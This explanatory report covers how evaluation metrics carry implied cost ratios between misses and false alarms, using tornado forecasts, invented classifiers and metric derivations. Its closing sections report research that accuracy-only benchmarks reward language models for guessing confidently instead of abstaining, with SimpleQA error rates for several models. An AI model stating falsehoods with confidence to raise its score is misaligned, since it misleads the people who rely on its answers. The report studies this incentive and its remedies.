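# How error-cost conventions in evaluation metrics shape the mistakes AI systems make

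## Errors, thresholds and costs

Many AI systems sort cases into those that need attention and those that do not. Banks use them to flag card payments, hospitals to flag patients who may be in danger, and researchers to flag papers worth reading. A system makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a case it should have left alone, and a false negative, or miss, when it leaves alone a case it should have flagged. The two mistakes seldom do equal harm, and a system that makes fewer of one usually makes more of the other. Anyone who builds or buys such a system therefore has to settle, openly or by default, how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

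An error-cost convention is a field's settled habit of treating one kind of mistake as worse than the other. Most fields have one, and it shows in the metrics and targets they use. Developers choose, tune and train AI systems by their scores, so a convention built into a metric helps determine which mistakes the finished system makes.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

One of the first disputes over such a metric concerned tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. According to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, 100 of the 2,803 forecasts were for a tornado. A tornado came in 28 of those cases and did not in the other 72. Tornadoes also came in 23 cases where Finley had forecast none. Finley reported accuracy, the percentage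 of forecasts that were correct, which works out at 96.6% overall.

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have scored 98.2%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) recounts that a letter in *Science* had already remarked that an "ignoramus" could do about as well. Finley had real skill, even though his accuracy was lower than that of always forecasting "no tornado". Ebert and Milne calculate that his 28 correct warnings were about 15 times as many as 100 random warnings would have produced.

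Gilbert blamed the assumption that tornadoes and their absence are equally hard to forecast. The result also follows from counting a missed tornado and a false alarm as one error each, as accuracy does. Finley made 95 errors, while never forecasting a tornado would have produced 51. But Finley also correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were better than never forecasting a tornado if one missed tornado was worse than about 2.6 false alarms (72 divided by 28). The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a similar calculation in November 1884, with a formula for the average profit per forecast. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives the formula as the number of correct warnings times the profit on each, minus the number of false alarms times the loss on each, all divided by the number of forecasts.

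People can disagree about how serious it is to miss a tornado. Ebert and Milne take the usual view that failing to forecast a severe event is far more serious than a false alarm. General William B. Hazen seems to have thought otherwise. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he ended tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

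Accuracy is still widely used. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

The results of any system that makes yes-or-no decisions fit in a table with four cells, like Finley's. Two cells count the two kinds of mistake. The other two count true positives, which are true cases that the system flags, and true negatives, which are other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which two systems sort the same 10,000 cases, 100 of which are true cases.

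| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 95 | 60 |
| False negatives (misses) | 5 | 40 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 990 | 50 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 9,850 |
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| Precision | 8.8% | 54.5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.5% |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. The false-positive rate is the share of false cases (9,900 in this example) that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are true, here 1%, and does not depend on the system.

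System A can do well on two of these rates and very badly on the third because prevalence is low. It flags only one in ten harmless cases, but there are 99 harmless cases for every true one, so more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

Most such systems compute a probability for each case and flag the case if that probability is above a set level, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate either rise or stay the same. A system's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold it uses. System A has 95% recall with a 10% false-positive rate, and System B has 60% recall with a 0.5% false-positive rate.

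### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and a case has probability p of being true. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × F. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal when p has the value

p* = F / (F + M)

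that is, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false positive plus the cost of a false negative. Above p* it is cheaper to flag, and below it cheaper to leave the case alone. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule its standard form in machine learning. Medicine had it earlier from Pauker and Kassirer, whose version Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate: treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one.

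The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The cost ratio, written FN:FP, is the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative. At 10:1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Among eleven cases at exactly that probability, on average one is true and ten are not. Flagging all eleven therefore prevents one miss and causes ten false alarms, which are equally bad at 10:1. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so a college should offer support to any student whose risk is above 9.1%, including many who would have stayed anyway.

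The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies. In an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats every patient with at least a 5% risk of disease is acting as if an untreated disease were 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. An implied cost ratio is the ratio under which a system's decisions, or the decisions a metric scores highest, would be the best ones, whether or not anyone chose it. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1:1.

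F and M are differences between outcomes. M is how much worse it is to miss a true case than to catch it, and F is how much worse it is to flag a harmless case than to leave it alone. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% when the payment is honest and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. For a $1,000 payment, a miss therefore costs $1,020 and a false alarm $40, so the bank should refuse at any fraud risk above about 4%. For a $20 payment, the threshold is about 34%. A single cost ratio for a whole stream of payments is therefore often an average over cases that differ a good deal.

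The other condition is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing turns out to be true. Flores and colleagues prove that the best threshold equals the relative cost of a false positive when the model is calibrated. If it is not, the formula gives the wrong threshold. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 10% to cases that are true only 3% of the time. If misses are weighted 10:1 against false positives, the threshold is about 9%, so the system flags all of these cases even though none is worth flagging. Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment when a system ranks cases well but gives extreme probabilities.

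### Choosing between System A and System B

The same costs can determine which of two finished systems is better. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) express a system's total cost, beyond that of a perfect system, as the number of misses times the cost of a miss plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs r, System A costs 5r + 990 and System B costs 40r + 50. The two are equal when 35r = 940, so System A is better only if a miss costs more than about 27 times as much as a false alarm.

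| Cost ratio (FN:FP) | Best threshold | Cost of System A | Cost of System B | Cost of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 995 | 90 | 100 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 1,040 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 27:1 | 3.6% | 1,125 | 1,130 | 2,700 |
| 100:1 | 1.0% | 1,490 | 4,050 | 10,000 |

In the 10:1 row, System A is slightly worse than having no system, even though it catches 95% of positive cases and a 10:1 ratio seems to strongly favor catching them.

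The figure of 27 agrees with the threshold rule. Suppose System A flags everything that System B flags, plus 975 more cases. Of those extra cases, 35 are true, or 3.6%, which is the threshold at the break-even ratio. Anyone who prefers System A is therefore judging that a batch of cases with a 3.6% chance of being true is worth flagging.

The break-even ratio also depends on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were true and both systems kept their operating points, System A would miss 50 and raise 900 false alarms, while System B would miss 400 and raise about 45. System A would then be better if a miss was worse than about 2.4 false alarms. A developer's choice between the systems can therefore be wrong for someone who uses them where prevalence is different.

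### Flagging too much and claiming too much

A deployer, the organisation that uses a system, has its own cost ratio, even if nobody has written it down. Over-inclusion means flagging more cases than that ratio justifies, and under-inclusion means flagging fewer. So System A over-includes for a deployer whose ratio is 10:1, but it is much the better of the two systems for one whose ratio is 100:1.

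So a large number of false alarms does not prove over-inclusion. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that we should expect frequent false alarms from the body's defences, such as pain and anxiety, when responding does little harm and failing to respond could be catastrophic. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise loses $1. Someone who knows those odds perfectly should accept it, even though they will usually lose $1.

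Overconfidence means stating more certainty than the system's record supports. It differs from over-inclusion because it concerns what a system claims rather than how it acts. For example, two screeners might both flag a case for which the evidence supports a 5% chance that it is true, with one writing "5%" next to it and the other writing "high risk". If a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, both were right to flag the case; at 10:1, both should have left it alone. Whatever the ratio, only the second screener is overconfident. That screener may have meant only "above our threshold", but the next person to handle the case will read "high risk" as a claim about the odds and won't be able to recover the 5%.

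Overconfidence can also make a system include too few cases. A system that assigns a 1% probability to cases that are true 20% of the time is overconfident that they are harmless, and it will include too few of them when a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

Flags alone do not show which fault a system has. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that the same readiness to act can come from a stronger belief in the danger, a higher estimate of the cost of a miss, or greater certainty that the costs are unequal. Telling these apart requires the probabilities as well as the decisions. Yamin and colleagues collect both from language models by asking for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presenting the same case again with the costs included.

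### Three error-cost conventions

The discussion so far takes the cost ratio as given, but in practice it is the hardest number to get. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes it as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. The ratio also depends on what follows a flag. A false alarm matters little if a later check, usually by a human, catches it before anyone is harmed, but it can matter a lot if the flag itself triggers the action. Few people work out the ratio for themselves. They adopt their field's convention, and with it a ratio that suited the field's usual work.

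This report returns to three such conventions about which errors to avoid. Evidence reviewers, who gather all the research on a medical or policy question, worry about missing a study, so they ask for very high recall. Emergency clinicians worry about missing an emergency and accept that many of the patients they rush through will turn out to be well. Card-fraud teams watch precision because they worry about false alarms that block honest customers.

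## The cost ratio inside each metric

A metric can imply a cost ratio even if its formula doesn't include costs. The ratio depends on how likely a case must be to be true before flagging it raises the expected score. That probability is the threshold p* that maximizes the metric. By the threshold rule, p* is the right threshold for someone who thinks one miss is as bad as (1 − p*)/p* false alarms, so (1 − p*)/p* is the metric's implied cost ratio.

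Researchers rarely make this calculation. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) observe in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that people often pick a metric because others in their field use it. They ranked four standard classifiers on two public datasets by ten metrics, and the order changed radically from one metric to another.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy counts every mistake as one error, so its threshold is 50% and its implied cost ratio is 1:1. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, this treats a miss, which may end in death, as equal to a false alarm, which may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

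Hand and colleagues give an example in which the 50% threshold is useless. Suppose doctors divide people into groups, and between 45% and 49% of the people in every group are sick. The most accurate policy is to call everybody healthy, which is correct for more than half of them but misses every sick person.

When true cases are rare, accuracy barely depends on how many of them a system catches. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) writes accuracy as an average of two rates, weighted by prevalence:

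accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × true-negative rate

Here π is the prevalence, and the true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag. At a prevalence of 1%, a system that stops catching any true cases loses at most one percentage point.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to recall and the true-negative rate. With 100 true cases and 9,900 others, as in the example of Systems A and B, catching one more true case raises recall by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers the true-negative rate by 1/9,900. One catch therefore offsets 99 false alarms, so the implied cost ratio is 99:1 and the threshold is 1%, the same as the prevalence. For a prevalence of π, the ratio is (1 − π)/π. Ferrer (2022) reaches the same result in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, showing that balanced accuracy makes the cost of each mistake inversely proportional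 to how common that kind of case is.

Youden's J, a common summary of medical tests, is recall minus the false-positive rate. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two metrics rank systems identically. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) lists "Peirce Skill Score" among its other names, after C. S. Peirce's work of 1884. Finley's tornado forecasts have a J of 0.52, against zero for never forecasting a tornado. There were 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, so the implied cost ratio of a missed tornado to a false alarm is 54:1.

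That figure comes from how often tornadoes occurred, not from any judgment of the harm they do. Balanced accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1:1 on test data where half the cases are true, 9:1 where a tenth are, and 999:1 where one in a thousand is. A disease that becomes half as common does not become twice as bad to miss, though Lombardo and colleagues note that misclassifying a case from the rarer class is often the most costly mistake. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, calls both equal costs and costs in inverse proportion to class size "almost certainly inappropriate", because people adopt them for convenience.

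Balanced accuracy can also be high when most flags are wrong. A fraud detector that catches 99% of fraudulent payments and clears 99% of legitimate ones has a balanced accuracy of 99%. Hand, Christen and Ziyad calculate that if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the payments the detector flags are legitimate.

### F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. It belongs to a family called F-beta, which comes from document retrieval. F-beta is one minus "effectiveness", a measure in C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on the subject. With TP, FN and FP for the numbers of true positives, misses and false alarms,

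Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and setting it to 2 gives F2, which people use when they care more about recall than precision. β is an exchange rate between those two percentages. When recall is β times precision, the same small gain in either raises the score by the same amount. The exchange rate between misses and false alarms is a different number, which takes another step to find.

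The total number of true cases, TP + FN, is fixed. The bottom of the fraction therefore equals β² times that total, plus the number of cases flagged. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 1 to the bottom and, on average, (1 + β²)p to the top. This raises the score if (1 + β²)p is larger than the score already is. The threshold is therefore

p* = F / (1 + β²)

where F is the best score the system can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for F1: if the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is half the best F1. The implied cost ratio is (1 + β²)/F − 1.

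| Best score the system can reach | Ratio implied by F1 | Ratio implied by F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1:1 | 4:1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5:1 | 5.3:1 |
| 0.5 | 3:1 | 9:1 |
| 0.2 | 9:1 | 24:1 |

Since F1 cannot exceed 1, its threshold cannot exceed 50%. At its optimum, F1 never weighs a false alarm more heavily than a miss, so it is a poor fit for anyone who thinks false alarms are worse. A smaller β raises the limit on the threshold, to 80% for F0.5.

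More oddly, the ratio depends on how good the system is. If developers tune a strong system and a weak one for F1 on the same cases, the weak one ends up with a ratio that allows more false alarms for each miss avoided. The ratio also depends on the other cases in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the best policy flags a case with a probability of 10% if that is the highest in the batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, the threshold is about one third, so the best policy doesn't flag the 10% case.

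F1 penalizes an extra miss more than an extra false alarm unless the system is perfect. The formula gives FN and FP the same weight, but each extra miss also removes a true positive. Many users nonetheless believe that F1 treats the two mistakes equally. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues describe it that way in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, and call it the main metric for classifiers in their field. They also set thresholds by an explicit cost ratio on five security datasets. Where the costs of the two mistakes differed, this reduced the total cost by an average of 49% compared with the F1 threshold. Some reduction was to be expected, since they used the same costs to set the thresholds and to measure the result, but half the total is a large amount to lose through the choice of metric.

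Ferrer objects to F-beta for another reason. The numerator of 1 − Fβ is a total cost that counts each miss as β² false alarms, and the denominator grows with the number of flags. If two systems have the same total cost, the one that flags more cases therefore gets the higher F-beta, whether or not the extra flags are correct. For example, if 100 of 1,000 cases are true, a system that misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms makes 100 errors. That is as many as a system that flags nothing, yet its F1 is above 0.6. Ferrer thinks anyone who cares more about misses should explicitly give them a higher cost.

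### Why an uninformative system should flag everything

Suppose a system has no information and gives all 10,000 cases the same 1% probability. If it flags 100 cases at random, the expected result is one true positive and an F1 of 0.01. If it flags 1,000, the expected F1 is about 0.018, and if it flags everything, the F1 is 0.0198. Lipton and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, each additional flag from an uninformative system raises the expected F1, so flagging every case maximizes it.

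The threshold formula gives the same result. Half of 0.0198 is 0.0099, or 0.99%, just below the 1% probability that every case has. The implied cost ratio is 100:1, compared with 1:1 for a perfect system on the same data. The uninformative system would have the highest accuracy if it flagged nothing, and its balanced accuracy would be 50% whether it flagged everything or nothing.

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels, can hide a classifier that would be too poor to deploy on its own, such as one with an F1 of 0.02. Lipton and colleagues built a model to tag biomedical articles with terms from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of 26,853 labels, and set its thresholds to maximise macro F1. The model had almost no useful information for predicting some very rare labels. The threshold was 0.46 for "Humans" but about 0.0002 for "Platypus", and the system attached "Platypus"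 and several other rare labels to more than a third of the test articles. When the researchers instead maximised F1 over all labels pooled together, they saw nothing odd in the predictions.

Tuning on limited data can produce the opposite failure. Developers usually choose the threshold that did best on a sample, and a very high one can look best by chance. At a prevalence of 1%, this is a risk with samples of fewer than about 9,900 cases, according to Lipton and colleagues' formula. In their simulations with an uninformative model, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as true cases became rarer, although flagging everything was always the best policy.

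### Scoring Systems A and B

System A (95% recall, 990 false alarms) flags 975 more cases than System B (60% recall, 50 false alarms), and 3.6% of the extra cases are true. Each metric has a minimum share that must be true before the extra flags raise the score:

| Metric | System A | System B | Share of extra flags that must be true | Same share as a cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.99 | 50% | 1:1 |
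| F1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 28.6% | 2.5:1 |
| F2 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 11.8% | 7.5:1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1% | 99:1 |

The actual share of 3.6% corresponds to the break-even ratio of about 27:1. Metrics that imply a lower ratio rank System B first. Balanced accuracy implies a higher ratio and ranks System A first.

F2 and F3 both still rank System B first by a wide margin, even though F2 is known as the recall-weighted choice. The ranking changes only when β reaches about 4, where F-beta implies a cost ratio of 27:1. A team that switched from F1 to F2 because it was worried about misses would still select System B, which misses 40% of the true cases.

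The value of β is a poor guide to how F-beta will rank a given set of systems. Piérard and colleagues point out that F1 sometimes ranks systems exactly as precision alone or recall alone would. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) looks for the β whose ranking lies midway between the precision and recall rankings. In one example with 16 systems, that β is 0.43.

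### Recall floors and false-positive budgets

Recall alone implies an infinite cost ratio, since false alarms never lower it, and anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Precision alone has the opposite defect. Misses never lower it, so the safest policy is to flag only the surest case. In fields where one rate matters most, people therefore tend to set a limit on it and optimise something else within that limit. For example, they might require a system to catch at least 95% of true cases (a recall floor) or to flag no more than 1% of harmless ones (a false-positive budget).

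Limits of this kind don't specify how many false alarms a miss is worth. System A meets a 95% recall floor and System B does not, and that would still be true if System A raised 9,000 false alarms instead of 990. Under a 1% false-positive budget, System B qualifies and System A does not, however harmful a miss may be. With a recall floor, one more catch is worth any number of false alarms if it brings the system up to the floor, and nothing once the floor is met.

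A cost ratio does emerge once the system runs, and it depends on the data. Suppose reviewers are reading documents in order of estimated relevance and have found 94 of the 100 relevant ones. If they must read 500 more to find the 95th, they have accepted 499 false alarms to avoid one miss in order to meet the recall floor. In an easier collection they might need to read only 20 more, a ratio of 19:1. They followed the same rule both times and chose neither ratio. Work saved over sampling, the usual measure of effort at a recall floor, does not show how much reading it took to find the last few relevant documents.

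A limit makes more sense when it reflects a resource that really is limited, a justification that a 95% floor lacks when a field has simply inherited it from earlier work. Flores and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds. If a hospital has ten free beds, it must choose which ten patients get them, and a metric such as precision at k, the precision among the k highest-ranked cases, suits that choice. Each flagged patient then takes a bed that another patient would otherwise have had.

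### AUC and the model's own scores

The metrics above measure performance at one threshold, whereas AUC covers every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold or a cost, and Hand counts this objectivity among its attractions.

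Hand objects that AUC contains costs anyway, and that they differ from model to model. For any cost ratio, some threshold gives the lowest cost. A weighted average of these lowest costs over many cost ratios gives an overall measure of the model. Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. A threshold counts for more if the model gives more cases a score near it.

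Suppose 20% of cases are true. A sharp model might give most cases a probability of about 1% and the rest a probability near 100%, while a vague model gives nearly all of them about 20%. Comparing the two by AUC means judging the sharp model largely at cost ratios near 99:1 and the vague one largely near 4:1. Hand likens this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the problem and should not change with the model.

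Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from the overly optimistic assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider a user who instead uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold. If the cost of a false alarm is equally likely to be any share, from 0 to 100%, of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, then expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model. They add that nobody disputes AUC as a measure of ranking.

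The reply makes AUC consistent only for a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold. Under one version of its assumptions, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the user so often sets the threshold badly. Someone who wants to set the threshold by cost needs a different measure. A high AUC is good evidence that a model ranks cases correctly, but much weaker evidence of how it performs at a particular cost ratio.

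This would matter less if one model were usually better at every threshold, because that model would be the better choice whatever the costs. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets in which this happened on only one dataset.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies a single distribution of costs to every model. Its original default puts the most weight on equal costs, which is awkward in fields where one mistake is plainly worse than the other. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) reconsiders that default and repeats that the distribution must be the same for all classifiers applied to a problem.

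### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are computed from the probabilities a system outputs, so they need no threshold either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true case and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the system gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

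Both are also averages over cost ratios, with weights that do not depend on the model. Flores and colleagues set out this result, parts of which date from the 1960s. Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss; c is also the best threshold. Up to a constant factor, the Brier score is the average cost of the system's decisions when every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the user always sets the threshold at c.

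That spread puts half the weight on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Cost ratios above 10:1 get only 9% of the weight, and those above 99:1 get 1%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* criticizes the Brier score for this reason and recommends that doctors compare tests at thresholds they might use. Bounded versions of both scores try to address this criticism by averaging only over a plausible range.

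Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the ranges from 1:1 to 10:1, 10:1 to 100:1, and 100:1 to 1,000:1 count equally. It therefore gives extreme ratios and extreme confidence far more weight than the Brier score does. If a system lowers the probability of a true case from 10% to 0.1%, its Brier penalty for that case rises from 0.81 to just under 1, while its log loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. The change is serious for a user who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because that user would flag the case at 10% but not at 0.1%.

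*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* places log loss, squared error and the error rate in one family of losses, each corresponding to a different belief about the costs. The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, fits someone who is sure the two costs are equal. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, fits someone who finds every threshold equally plausible.

### Which metrics researchers use

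Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from the conferences ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, to identify the papers with yes-or-no classifiers and list the metrics those papers reported.

| Share of papers with yes-or-no classifiers that report it | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
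| AUC | second to accuracy | second to accuracy | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers at all three conferences. The main pattern held with a stronger model. The researchers also checked a few papers by hand and found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable, but whether a paper really used precision and recall as metrics was sometimes a judgement call.

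Flores and colleagues also sort metrics by the kind of decision each one suits. They ask whether each case can be decided on its own or a quota limits the number of flags, and whether the threshold is known in advance.

| | Each case on its own | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit; accuracy if costs are equal | Precision at k, recall at k |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

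They argue that most real uses belong in the bottom-left cell, with separate decisions and an uncertain threshold, while most papers report metrics from other cells. The survey supports the claim about what papers report, but the evidence about real uses is weaker. The stronger model classed the decisions as overwhelmingly independent, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

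### Expected cost

If every metric contains a cost ratio, one remedy is to write the ratio down and score systems by it. Expected cost does this. It is the average cost per case:

expected cost = M × π × (1 − recall) + F × (1 − π) × false-positive rate

where M and F are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that it should replace F-beta and similar scores because it is easier to interpret and adapts to any application. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of it, with particular costs filled in. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) likewise recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-beta.

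The formula keeps prevalence separate from the two rates, so a deployer can use the prevalence they expect instead of the one in the test data. Ferrer's 2022 paper also divides the result by the lower cost of two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. A value above 1 means the system is worse than having none. At a cost ratio of 10:1, System A gets 1.04 and System B 0.45. At 100:1, System A gets 0.15 and System B 0.41. Neither System A's F1 of 0.16 nor its balanced accuracy of 0.93 shows that it is worse than having no system at 10:1.

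Expected cost is standard in speaker verification and language recognition, and the US standards institute NIST uses it in its regular evaluations of systems for both tasks. Ferrer knows of no other application where it is standard practice.

The usual reply is that nobody knows the costs. Hand, who wants costs made explicit, concedes that they are "typically extremely difficult to determine", even in financial services, where one might expect them to be clear. Lombardo and colleagues add that the system with the lowest error cost on the development data may not have the lowest in use.

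The other metrics have these difficulties too. A team that can't say whether a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms or 50 still assumes a ratio when it reports F1, and that ratio depends on how well the system performs. Lombardo and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of plausible costs when the exact figure is uncertain. Often even that is unnecessary. To choose between Systems A and B, a deployer only needs to know whether a miss is worse than about 27 false alarms, and many people who couldn't name an exact ratio could answer that.

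## How scoring selects for a way of failing

A metric's cost ratio affects nobody until someone acts on the score. The argument that scoring shapes a system's mistakes therefore has four premises:

1. The metric implies a cost ratio.
2. Developers choose, tune, train or prompt systems to score well on it.
3. The tendency that results persists when the system is in use.
4. Nothing later in the process reverses it.

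The calculations for F1, balanced accuracy and the other metrics support the first premise. The other three premises are empirical, and the evidence for them depends on how the score is used. Developers can use it to pick a model, set a threshold, weight the training data, reward a model during training or write a prompt.

### Picking the model that guesses

When a team builds several systems and keeps the one with the best score, the choice of metric can determine how the product fails without changing any of the systems. A team that selects by accuracy keeps System B, which has many misses, while a team that selects by balanced accuracy keeps System A, which has many false alarms. The same happens with models that screen research papers.

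In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of selection helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

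Accuracy implies a 1:1 cost ratio for yes-or-no classifiers, but not for models that can abstain. If answering a question counts as flagging it, a wrong answer is a false alarm, and abstaining from a question the model would have got right is a miss. Since a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining, false alarms carry no penalty, and the implied cost ratio of misses to false alarms is infinite, as it is for recall alone.

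OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and found a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

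These figures show which model the metric favours. They are weaker evidence about what developers do, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer of the two, despite its lower accuracy on this test. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues make the plausible claim that developers in practice select data, architectures and algorithms to optimise scores, but do not trace any particular decision to a score.

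They also describe a cause of errors unrelated to grading. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Even if that text contains no errors, the model cannot learn arbitrary facts it has barely seen. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to remove such errors. On this account, grading helps explain why it doesn't remove more of them.

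To test the incentive, the researchers tried a simple way of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a team that judged the technique by accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%.

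### Open rubrics

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts with a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. This is the threshold rule again, with t in place of p*. At a penalty of 9, one false alarm is as bad as nine misses.

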